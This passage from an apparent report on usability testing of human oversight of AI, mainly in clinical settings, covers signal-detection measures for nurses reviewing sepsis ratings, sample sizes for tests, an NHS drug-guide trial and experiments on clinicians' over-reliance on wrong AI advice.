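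Whether she should lean less depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With this mix of cases, a criterion of 0.51 is the best choice only if a missed case of sepsis is about 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. That ratio greatly understates the harm to a patient whose sepsis is missed. If a miss were ten times as bad, the best criterion would be about −0.6, and she would catch 37 of the 40 sepsis cases while examining 69 patients who did not have sepsis. For alerts, a needless override is the worse mistake because it means dismissing a patient who has sepsis. The team should therefore analyse low-risk ratings and alerts separately.

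A low d′ and a high c also have different remedies. A low d′ means the nurse lacks information or skill, so the developer could show the readings behind each rating or teach nurses what the system's typical errors look like. A high c means she needs a lot of evidence before she rejects a rating. Perhaps her manager complains about unnecessary examinations, in which case a better screen will not help much. Simpler statistics don't separate these two problems. A colleague who also caught 24 of the 40 faulty ratings but rejected 48 of the sound ones would have the same hit rate but a d′ of only 0.78. Overall accuracy is even less useful here, because the nurse gets 84% of the cases right and someone who accepted every rating would get 80%.

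Her results would look different on a ward, where faulty ratings are much rarer. Suppose only 1% of low-risk ratings were faulty and her two rates stayed the same. Among 1,000 ratings, she would catch six of the ten faulty ones and examine 99 patients who were fine. Only about one in 18 of her extra examinations would find anything, compared with more than half in the test. After some weeks, many people would examine fewer patients, and c would rise. A test that includes many faulty ratings is therefore likely to overstate the share an overseer catches at work.

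The method also requires the team to know which outputs are faulty. For sepsis, doctors can look at what happened to the patient. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. If a benefit officer has to spot unfair decisions, the team must first choose a definition, and another team might choose a different one.

### What 15 people can show

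If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that a given participant won't run into it is 1 − p. With n independent participants, the chance that the test reveals the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

A test with fifteen people will probably reveal a problem that affects one user in ten and probably miss one that affects one in a hundred. An error made by one nurse in a hundred is common when thousands of nurses carry out the task every day.

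A clean result reveals even less about how often people fail. If 18% of all nurses would make a certain error, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 15 in the test made it. With the usual 95% confidence, a test without failures shows only that the rate is below about 18%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. The developer cannot reach that number by giving 15 nurses 20 alerts each, because a nurse who misunderstands the page once will probably misunderstand it every time.

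Failures are more informative. If four of 15 nurses dismiss the repeat alert, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%, and even 8% is too high for a critical task.

The FDA doubts that a formula can give the correct sample size, since people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem and one problem can lead to another. It bases its minimum of 15 participants on an experiment by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people with different levels of computer experience used the same software. Random samples of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but one sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

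Those percentages look better than the ones in the table above, partly because they count only known problems. A problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60 people, in which case it would not be on the list. The software was not AI, but that does not change the arithmetic.

The FDA uses the test to learn which part of a device caused an error and why, not to estimate error rates. One well-explained failure can be enough. Fifteen people are a reasonable number for finding faults in a procedure, but a developer who sees no errors among them has no basis for advertising an error rate of zero.

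### What AI adds

The usability consultant Engler (2026) writes in *UX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte* that how much of this method carries over depends on how people work with the AI system. If the system presents a finished result, such as a highlighted area on a scan, the existing methods mostly work, but interviews become more important because errors tend to arise in how people interpret the result. The sepsis alert is a result of this kind. Emergo by UL, reading the FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), adds that the maker of a sepsis-prediction tool should check whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert. The draft has an appendix on usability evaluation, and Engler understands it as asking developers to test information about a system's limits and performance even where no critical task depends on that information.

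Systems built on language models are harder to test because they may answer the same question differently each time. Two nurses in the same staged scenario would face different tasks, and a second test with another 15 people could produce different findings. Engler thinks that statistically sound results would need many more sessions than anyone could realistically observe. He suggests sessions without an observer, which the team evaluates from logs, questionnaires and screen recordings. A team could also add a usability evaluation to a clinical study. Participants make diagnoses with the system, an experienced specialist diagnoses the same cases independently, and the team investigates every disagreement.

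A small test can reveal more if the developer first runs the model on thousands of old cases, without participants, and counts how often its answers are misleading. The test team then picks some of the misleading answers and shows the same ones to every nurse. If 2% of answers are misleading and nurses miss 40% of those, about 0.8% of all answers will mislead a nurse. This works less well for long conversations, because the nurse's own questions affect what the system writes next.

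Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Engler presents a method from Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) for measuring both. Each participant decides alone, looks at the system's recommendation and decides again. The researchers then calculate the share of wrong recommendations that the participant resisted and the share of correct ones that she followed. Comparing the two decisions shows whether the system changed her mind, which the hit rate cannot show. Engler objects that deciding alone first is not always possible and changes how hard people think. A nurse on a real ward, for example, does not write down her own estimate of every patient's risk before an alert appears.

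Someone who watches a partly autonomous system may do nothing for most of the session, so there are few actions to record. Engler recommends interrupting simulations of such systems to ask participants about the situation. For example, a team could freeze the screen of a remote assistant for driverless cars and ask where the car is, why it has stopped and what it will do next. An assistant who cannot answer was not really supervising the car, even if nothing went wrong. The interruptions may also keep participants more alert than usual.

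Updates raise the question of when to test again, and Langer and colleagues say that changes of personnel do too. For a modified device, the FDA allows testing to cover only the tasks that the change affects, directly or indirectly. Indirect effects are easy to overlook with AI. If an update halves the number of false alerts without changing any screens, nurses who learned to ignore the old alerts may keep ignoring the new ones, although a larger share of them is correct. To detect this, the team would have to recruit nurses who have used the old version, because newcomers do not have the habit.

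Some of this is starting to enter standards. IEC 62366-1 is the main international standard for the usability of medical devices. The consultancy Johner Institute points out that, unlike the FDA, it does not formally require a usability test. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), a position paper that Engler edited with Martin Stangenberg, Christian Johner and others, identifies what is particular to AI and recommends ways to find, evaluate and reduce the risks of use at each step of the standard's process.

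The paper became the basis for IEC TS 62366-3, a planned supplement to the standard that will contain guidance but no requirements, according to BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices*. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists 25 September 2026 as the date for a committee draft on its page *IEC TS 62366-3 ED1*. In August, Engler said that the recommendations so far hardly went beyond the existing standard and mostly concerned systems that present finished results. He would like to add test methods for systems based on language models. The FDA has not settled the matter either. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asks for views on how to evaluate medical devices with generative AI before and after they reach the market.

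### Seven recommendations from Mathias and colleagues

Rebecca Mathias and colleagues take a broader view in *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a guide for manufacturers and evaluators in the journal NEJM AI. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarises it. The researchers studied standards, regulators' guidelines and the literature, consulted experts, and identified seven risks. People may misinterpret outputs, trust a system too much or too little, adopt its recommendations uncritically, lose skills, or suffer stress from the technology. Hospitals may start using the system for conditions it was not meant for, and changes to the system or its operating modes may cause errors.

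In response, the researchers make seven recommendations. As TU Dresden describes them, manufacturers should:

- define who uses the system, in what context, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system
- present results so that users can easily understand them
- fit the system into existing clinical work
- provide training where users need it
- provide a safe fallback in case the system fails
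- keep monitoring use after launch, including misuse and over-reliance, and correct problems
- tell users about changes so that they can adjust how they work

The recommendations are deliberately general so that they apply to many kinds of device, and they contain no pass marks. They are based on documents and expert opinion, and the researchers have not yet tested them in pilot projects.

For the sepsis system, a test could cover much of this list. The team can check whether nurses understand the ratings, whether the training was sufficient and whether the ward copes when the lead suspends the alerts. It can also simulate the period right after an update. It is harder to test for loss of skill or the gradual spread of a system to patients it was not designed for, because both take months or years.

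### What a short staged test misses

Participants in a two-hour session know that someone is watching and that something is going to happen. The FDA warns that people in a test can be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful. They are also rarely bored when a fault occurs every ten minutes, whereas a remote assistant may watch cars drive correctly for most of a night before one misreads a police officer's signal. The team could run a few shift-length sessions with a single fault near the end, but each would take a whole shift of staff time and yield one observation.

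Workload is easier to simulate, up to a point. Actors can interrupt the nurse and telephones can ring, but a simulation can't reproduce her third night shift in a row or the patients she has taken over from a sick colleague. Some of these effects appear only on a real ward. The FDA recommends testing in actual use where a simulation cannot capture how people work, once simulated tests have shown that the device is reasonably safe. It adds that participants in clinical studies often get more training and closer supervision than they would in normal practice.

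Overseers also change as they get used to a system. *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (2020) discusses problems that arise when people work with devices that prompt, warn or advise them. It cites a review suggesting that some of these problems affected as many as 6–11% of users' decisions. The causes include the algorithm's accuracy, the interface's design and the user's adaptation to the device. A nurse who checks every low-risk rating in her first week may have stopped by her sixth month, because the ratings were nearly always right. Meanwhile, the system may have become less accurate as the patients changed. A test before launch cannot measure these later changes in the nurse or the system.

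Software can record how people use it. Engler compares such logs to a flight recorder and notes that they exist only if the developer builds them. A log of how long nurses look at an alert before dismissing it, in the first month and in the twelfth, would show any change in their habits, which a two-hour session could not.

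## Experiments on authors' predictions and on tested guidance

There would be little need to watch nurses use the procedures if a developer's staff, or specialists it hires, could predict where nurses will go wrong, or if pages rewritten after a test worked no better than the originals. Researchers have run experiments on both questions using voicemail, brochures, websites and drug guides, but none involved an AI system.

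### Predicting where other people will struggle

Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The training company OpenSesame describes the task as learning basic functions of a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. People with more expertise made worse predictions and tended to underestimate the time. Because the experts in this first study could have differed from the novices in other ways, Hinds manipulated expertise experimentally in a second study and got the same result. Techniques meant to correct the underestimation did little to help people with more expertise.

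These results support the premise that people who know a system well cannot fully set that knowledge aside. But Hinds measured predictions of how long tasks would take, while a developer mostly needs to predict errors. An engineer might expect a nurse to find the help-line number in 20 seconds when she needs two minutes, and still know which step will confuse her.

Hinds also suggests that people with intermediate expertise may predict best. For the sepsis page, that could be a nurse who learned the system last month or the person who trains new nurses, either of whom would be easy to ask.

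A later set of four experiments, *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, may help to explain the problem. Participants studied trivia questions and estimated, over several rounds, what percentage of novices would know each answer. Their own knowledge distorted their estimates, apparently because they had few useful clues about what other people knew. If that is right, telling engineers to imagine themselves as nurses won't help much, but showing them recordings of nurses using the page might.

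In *Expert judgements versus reader feedback*, Menno de Jong and Leo Lentz came closer to the experiment a developer would want. They asked 15 technical writers to predict what problems readers would have with a public information brochure. Thirty people from the brochure's target audience evaluated it by marking good and bad passages, answering a questionnaire and commenting as they used the text. The two sets of problems overlapped little, and the writers predicted only a small proportion of those the readers reported.

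Technical writers resemble outside human-factors reviewers more than the engineers who built a system, so the study is evidence against relying on specialist review alone, but weaker evidence about the developer's own read-through. It is limited as evidence about safety, because a reader can complain about a passage and still follow it correctly, or misread one without complaint. Some of the problems that only the writers named may have been real but unnoticed by the readers. A developer who consults both groups will get a longer list of problems than one who consults either alone, but the experiment does not show which of those problems would have caused harm.

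### When professionals evaluate the same product

A usability test replaces predictions with observations, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a problem. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, gave four evaluators the same videotapes of four test sessions. Together they found 93 different problems, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% were each found by only one. They agreed more about severe problems, but only 41% of those were found by all four, and 22% were each found by only one. If the developer of the sepsis system had one person analyse its recordings, that person could easily miss a severe problem visible on the tape.

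Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, has studied the same thing on a larger scale in his Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE), in which professionals evaluate the same product independently. In the fourth round, CUE-4, 17 teams examined a New York hotel's website. Nine teams ran usability tests and eight did expert reviews. They reported 340 different issues, of which 205 were each reported by only one team. The researchers classified 61 of those 205 as serious or critical.

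According to the research-software company dscout, the tests and the expert reviews in CUE-4 found mostly the same issues. That can be true only of issues that several teams reported, since an issue reported by one team came from one method. Even so, it supports expert review and seems to conflict with what De Jong and Lentz found. One possible explanation is that usability specialists book hotel rooms themselves and can stand in for a customer, but few have worked a night shift on a ward, so they are less able to stand in for the staff there.

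MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports that teams in the CUE studies generally still disagreed after Molich added controls. Critics had objected that the teams in most of the studies found different problems because they could choose their own methods, tasks and participants. In CUE-9, Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car rental website. They found more than 200 problems, but more than half of the professionals agreed on only a few of them. They also often disagreed widely about how severe a problem was.

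The size of the effect varies widely. If two evaluators each list ten problems and have three in common, they have found 17 different problems between them, and their agreement is 3/17, or 18%. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* gives a similar average, 17%, for evaluations with few controls. Agreement ranges from 5% to 65% across methods and studies, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. Part of the disagreement may come from how problems are counted. If one evaluator writes that the lead could not find the stop control and another writes that the menu has a misleading label, somebody has to decide whether they mean the same problem.

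Discussion among evaluators may hide their disagreement. In *Usability Inspections by Groups of Specialists*, 11 specialists inspected a website individually and then met in four groups to combine their findings. They felt they agreed, although they had observed different things. A developer who wants to know how much two analysts agree should therefore collect their separate lists before they meet.

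Measurements are more consistent between teams than lists of problems are. In CUE-8, 15 teams measured the usability of the car rental website Budget.com (Molich and colleagues, 2010). Their approaches differed widely, but teams that used similar ones often got similar results. This is another reason to define success before a test. Two observers can probably agree on whether a nurse reached the bedside within ten minutes, even if they disagree about why she was late.

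The evaluator effect makes it risky to rely on a single test of a procedure. If an outside team finds a serious problem with suspending the alerts, the fact that the developer's own team did not find it is weak evidence that the problem does not exist. The outside team's list of problems will also be incomplete, and its severity ratings are partly opinion. For critical tasks, at least two people should analyse the recordings separately, and the developer should investigate a serious problem even if only one analyst reports it.

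### Nurses with the old and the revised drug guide

The experiment closest to overseers' work took place in British hospitals. The NHS Injectable Medicines Guide covers more than 350 intravenous medicines, and people open it online about three million times a year. Nurses usually consult it step by step as they prepare a dose.

Jones, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *User Testing to Improve Retrieval and Comprehension of Information in Guidelines*, tested whether nurses could find and understand important information in the guide. In 36 of 340 cases, they could not. The researchers revised the guide over three rounds of testing. They added equations and tables for calculating doses, dilutions and infusion rates, divided the text into more subsections and made the wording clearer. With the revised version, nurses failed in 3 of 340 cases.

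Preparing a dose on a busy ward is harder than finding it on a page, so Jones, McGrogan and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 273 nurses and midwives on duty at four NHS trusts (*User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, 2020). Each prepared one infusion of voriconazole, a high-risk medicine that has to be dissolved, diluted and given at a controlled rate. They worked where they normally prepare medicines, with the usual interruptions, and gave the dose to a training manikin's arm. At random, 133 used the current guide and 140 used the revised one, which contained the same information.

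The researchers renamed the drug "bathicillin" so that nobody could work from memory. The box of 25 vials included one expired vial and one labelled with a different drug's name. An observer recorded errors on a form that allowed for up to 30, and a privacy filter on the laptop kept him from seeing which version the nurse had. A panel of two doctors, three pharmacists and two nurses then scored the potential harm of each error from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death). Errors with a mean score of 3 to 7 counted as moderate, and those above 7 counted as severe.

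The primary outcome was the share of simulations with at least one moderate or severe error in a step that required the guide. The researchers had based the size of the experiment on this outcome.

| Outcome | Current guide | User-tested guide | Comparison (95% confidence interval) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one moderate or severe guide-related error (primary outcome) | 59% | 49% | Risk ratio 0.82 (0.66 to 1.02) | No |
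| No guide-related errors | 20% | 48% | Risk ratio 2.46 (1.68 to 3.60) | Yes |
| At least one moderate or severe error unrelated to the guide | 82% | 89% | Risk ratio 1.09 (0.98 to 1.20) | No |
| No errors unrelated to the guide | 8% | 4% | Risk ratio 0.45 (0.19 to 1.30) | No |
| Median time to prepare and start the infusion | 13.0 min | 11.4 min | 1.6 min faster (0.2 to 3.0) | Yes |

The experiment did not establish that the revised guide prevents moderate and severe errors. The confidence interval for the primary outcome runs from a 34% reduction in risk to a 2% increase. The researchers base their conclusion that user testing reduces the number of errors on a secondary outcome, the share of nurses who made no guide-related errors, even minor ones. That share more than doubled, and so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

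The experiment was probably too small to settle the primary question. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the error rate, from 30% to 15%. The rate with the current guide was twice as high as they had assumed, and the difference between the groups was about 11 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require roughly 330 nurses in each group.

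With the revised guide, dose errors fell from 29 to 10 and infusion rate errors from 40 to 13. The instruction in the current guide was to "give over 1–3 hours (maximum rate 3 mg/kg/hour)". At the prescribed dose of 6 mg/kg, the infusion had to last at least two hours, but some nurses used the first number and gave it over one hour. The revised guide replaced the range with an equation and a table. Other nurses, when measuring the dose, forgot that the powder adds to the volume of the liquid it dissolves in. The revised guide included an equation for that too.

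Errors of technique in dissolving and diluting the drug did not fall. Nurses made 56 with the current guide and 64 with the revised one, nearly all of them moderate. Each group also made 12 errors in flushing the patient's line. Without the errors of technique, moderate or severe guide-related errors fell from 73 with the current guide to 34 with the revised one. This after-the-fact calculation proves little by itself, but it suggests where user testing helped. In the earlier sessions, nurses had to find and explain information, which would reveal a confusing calculation but might not reveal mistakes with a syringe. For the same reason, the clinical lead in the sepsis test should have to suspend the alerts on a working copy of the system, not just explain how.

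The researchers acknowledge that the revised guide's unfamiliar format may have made nurses pay more attention. But it does not seem to have made them more careful in general, because errors unrelated to the guide, such as touching a sterile part, did not decrease. The novelty could still have made them read the guide more closely, and that effect would wear off.

Nurses with the revised guide also felt more certain of their decisions. Their median uncertainty score was 16 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27 for the other nurses. When the researchers showed everyone both versions, at least 87% of each group preferred the revised one. Yet about half of the nurses who used it still made a moderate or severe guide-related error, so their greater confidence is not evidence that they prepared the dose safely.

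Errors were more common in the simulations than in ordinary care. Nurses made at least one error in 98% of the simulations, whereas observational studies find errors in 35–48% of intravenous doses. The drug was new to every nurse, they could not ask a colleague, and nobody double-checked the dose, as someone often would on a British ward. Jones and colleagues expect the relative difference between the guides to hold for unusual or complex medicines, but say that a nurse's familiarity with a drug might reduce the benefit of a better guide.

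The study's independence also has weaknesses. The observer was the first author, and participants often revealed which version they had by what they said or did. Another author, D. K. Raynor, has a position at Luto Research, a company that sells user testing. Random allocation, a fixed form and blind analysis limit how much this could affect the results. A second researcher who watched video of 28 simulations recorded almost the same errors, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

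That figure is far better than any in the evaluator-effect studies, probably because the observers used a form. Both were checking whether a nurse had carried out particular steps correctly, while Molich's professionals had to decide for themselves what was a problem. But two observers can agree perfectly about the errors listed on a form and both miss one that isn't listed. A test of an oversight procedure therefore needs a form for the critical tasks and some open observation.

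*Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* models the effect of testing the injectable medicines guide, which bears on the objection that testing costs more than it saves. In the model, user testing prevented enough harm to save money overall in high-risk situations, such as giving an unfamiliar drug. The result was less certain in lower-risk situations, but the probability that testing was cost-effective stayed above 70%. The certainty depended partly on how well user testing works, which the experiment did not settle for the more harmful errors. Thousands of wards also share the cost of one national guide, while a small developer with three hospital customers would have to recover the cost of its test from those three.

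### Patient information and a computer manual

Most user testing of health information concerns text for patients. EU law, for example, requires manufacturers to test the leaflets that come with medicines. According to *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial*, at least eight in ten readers must be able to find and understand each item tested.

In *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it fit for purpose?*, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011) applied the same method to the sheet that tells patients about a clinical trial before they decide whether to join. The original sheet, for a leukaemia trial called AML16, had ten pages and 3,200 words. Fifty people aged 55 or over tested the sheet in three rounds, and the researchers revised it after the first two. They then randomly assigned another 123 people to the original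 or the revised version and interviewed 116 of them, asking each to find and explain 21 facts about the trial.

With the original sheet, 8 of 55 people (15%) found and understood all 21 facts, compared with 40 of 61 (66%) with the revised sheet. All seven people who dropped out had the original sheet, but this can't explain the result, because that group's figure would have been only 24% even if all seven had got everything right. People took 42 minutes on average to answer the questions with the original sheet and 26 with the revised one.

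One question was what the trial was meant to find out. Only 18 of the 55 people with the original sheet could find and explain the answer, compared with 49 of the 61 with the revised one. Once people had found a fact, they nearly always understood it, with no significant difference between the two versions. Knapp and colleagues think the new structure and layout may have mattered more than the new wording. This suggests checking how long overseers take to find the right step in an oversight procedure before debating how that step is worded.

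The earlier rounds of testing also show a weakness of the eight-in-ten rule. The original sheet met that standard on 18 of the 21 questions, yet 17 of the 20 people who tested it got at least one fact wrong. A procedure with several steps has the same problem. If 90% of overseers can do each of five steps correctly, and errors at different steps are independent, only 59% will complete the whole procedure correctly. A test of an oversight procedure should therefore report how many participants did every step correctly.

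Readers may still dislike a leaflet that passes testing. In the survey *Medication literacy and its social contextuality*, most respondents rated the information in medicine leaflets and on packages fairly well, but about two-thirds called it too technical. The survey measured opinions, so it does not show that these people misunderstood their medicines.

In a much older comparison, Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues at IBM (1987) tested the Minimal Manual, which they had designed around the difficulties people have when they teach themselves to use a computer. It was shorter than other manuals, helped learners divide their attention between the page and the screen, and trained them to recognise and recover from errors. In two experiments, people learned more efficiently with it than with an otherwise comparable commercial manual. Training in error recovery would suit the sepsis page, which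 has nothing on what to do if the clinical lead suspends the wrong ward.

These experiments all compare an original text with a new one, so they can't separate the effect of user testing from that of a skilled rewrite. Knapp and colleagues revised their sheet using the test results, good design practice and their own expertise. They claim that expert review alone could not have found the sheet's weaknesses, but no group in their experiment read a version that experts had revised without user testing. Raynor was a director of Luto Research, which recruited the participants, and the designer of the revised sheet sells graphic design to the pharmaceutical industry. A specialist who had spent the same time on the original might have achieved much of the improvement, though the results from De Jong and Lentz suggest that they would have worked on different problems.

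### From drug guides to AI oversight

Nurses who prepare infusions and people who oversee AI systems both follow written guidance under time pressure, and their mistakes can injure someone. The parts of an oversight procedure that resemble the drug guide are therefore likely to benefit from user testing too. They include the number to call, the scope of a suspension, and thresholds that the overseer has to calculate, such as a rate of false alerts that calls for escalation. The benefit should be greatest for rare tasks, because a nurse who answers alerts every day will soon stop looking at the page. A clinical lead who suspends the alerts for the first time in a year will have to rely on it, much like a nurse preparing "bathicillin".

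The comparison is weaker for the first part of an overseer's job, which is to notice that something is wrong. Every nurse in the experiment knew that she had to prepare a drug and that the guide was her only source of instructions. But a nurse who sees a low risk score has no reason to open the page unless she suspects the score is wrong, however well the developer has tested the page.

The drug guide also had correct answers, which any careful reader could work out with an equation. For example, a dose of 6 mg per kilogram given at 3 mg per kilogram per hour takes two hours. A nurse has no such equation for checking whether a particular sepsis score is wrong. Better guidance could make her more willing to examine patients (a lower c), but it would help her tell faulty scores from sound ones (a higher d′) only if it gave her new information.

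Each nurse also prepared only one dose, and the guide stayed the same, so the experiment did not test for habits that form over months or for the effects of updating the guide.

The evaluator effect carries over to AI more easily, because it concerns the people who analyse tests. It may even be larger there. When a benefit officer overrides an eligibility system, evaluators have to agree on whether the officer had a problem, as they would for a website user, and also on whether the system's decision was wrong.

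Researchers could run a direct experiment on AI guidance with existing methods. They could randomly give nurses the original sepsis page, a version revised by specialists without user testing, or a version revised after user testing. All three groups would see the same alerts and scores, some of them faulty, on the same screens. The specialists' version is needed to separate the benefit of testing from the benefit of a good rewrite. The researchers would count the correct alerts nurses dismissed, the faulty low scores they caught and the patients they examined needlessly.

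Such an experiment would be a research project, too large for a developer to repeat with every new page. By the calculation Jones and colleagues used, detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 15% requires 121 people in each group, or 363 for three groups, and more if the experiment makes several comparisons.

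## Experiments with people overseeing AI systems

Many researchers have tested how people respond to wrong AI advice. They often vary only the advice, giving one group correct recommendations and another group some wrong ones. This shows how easily wrong advice misleads people, but not whether a better oversight procedure would protect them. To test a procedure, a researcher has to keep the AI system the same and change the guidance, for example by warning only half of the participants.

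### How often people accept wrong advice

The participants most like the ward nurse with her sepsis alert were the 59 nurses and nine physicians in an online pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). Each participant reviewed 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the 21 were wrong by design. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then learned whether they had chosen correctly and won or lost ten points.

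Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). They made the right choice in 66% of cases, whereas rejecting every recommendation would have been right in 52%. The true acceptance rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. If all 50 were for wrong recommendations, participants accepted 54% of the wrong ones they decided on.

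Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale. Many apparently sensed a problem but accepted the recommendation anyway.

Physicians trained in AI are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

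Physicians who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free advice (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They were also 18 percentage points less likely to put the correct diagnosis first. The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, so if scores were unaffected on the three cases with sound advice, they were about 28 points lower on the other three.

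Every physician had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. An untrained group might have done even worse. But a developer should not assume that 20 hours of training will protect overseers from wrong advice.

Experience seems to offer some protection, at least in radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there.

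| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right and with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% and 20% | 63% and 23% |
| Moderate | 81% and 25% | 60% and 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% and 46% | 63% and 63% |

Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 ratings, so it may be luck that the most experienced readers were never misled. In the mammography study, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Newcomers did far worse, which is another reason to include them in a usability test.

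People also sometimes trust AI systems too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten, while in others clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the system. Clinicians sometimes lost trust in a system after seeing an error, even though it was performing as well as expected. A warning that makes nurses reject more faulty outputs could therefore also make them reject more sound ones.

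### A warning about discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a warning, though not on its own, in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. In the summer of 2023, each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played an investment game. The professionals earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

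About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a system that took both into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group how the system worked and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals given the discriminatory system followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. The fair system removed this bias, while the discriminatory one turned it into a bias against women. The discriminatory system also led to choices against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

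The professionals often overrode both systems, however. Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Their overrides did not cancel out the discrimination, so an inspector who only counted overrides would have wrongly concluded that oversight was working well.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion but shows little about the warning's effect, because only users of the discriminatory system received it. Without the warning, they might have followed the system even more often. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group that used the same system without the warning.

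The warning also gave no instructions. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so the warning could have included an instruction to disregard the grades for gender and nationality and compare the rest. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override. A developer could easily add this guidance and test its effect.

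Most participants also had a financial incentive to ignore the warning, because they would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, even from the discriminatory system. In the interviews, participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A clearer warning would not change the financial incentive or how participants saw their role.

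### Cues, explanations and sources

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, which were the same for every physician. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers had derived from the ratings of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the first group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

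This is direct evidence that what a developer shows overseers can make a difference, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. It is weaker evidence that better instructions would help, because the traffic light gave physicians information about the individual case that general advice could not have provided. The benchmark figure was closer to ordinary guidance, but physicians always received both, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

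The errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to spot, because the researchers had inserted them deliberately and another model would probably not have made the same ones. Models are more likely to share the mistakes they make by themselves, and if they did, the light would turn green for a wrong answer. A developer who wants to use such a light should test it on the system's real errors.

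Explanations are a more common remedy, with mixed results. In an older experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

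Those explanations each covered a single output. An explanation of how the whole system works is closer to what developers write in instructions for use. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment its writers ran, in which participants had this kind of explanation and used an algorithm over several rounds. The participants still did not learn to disregard the algorithm's poor recommendations.

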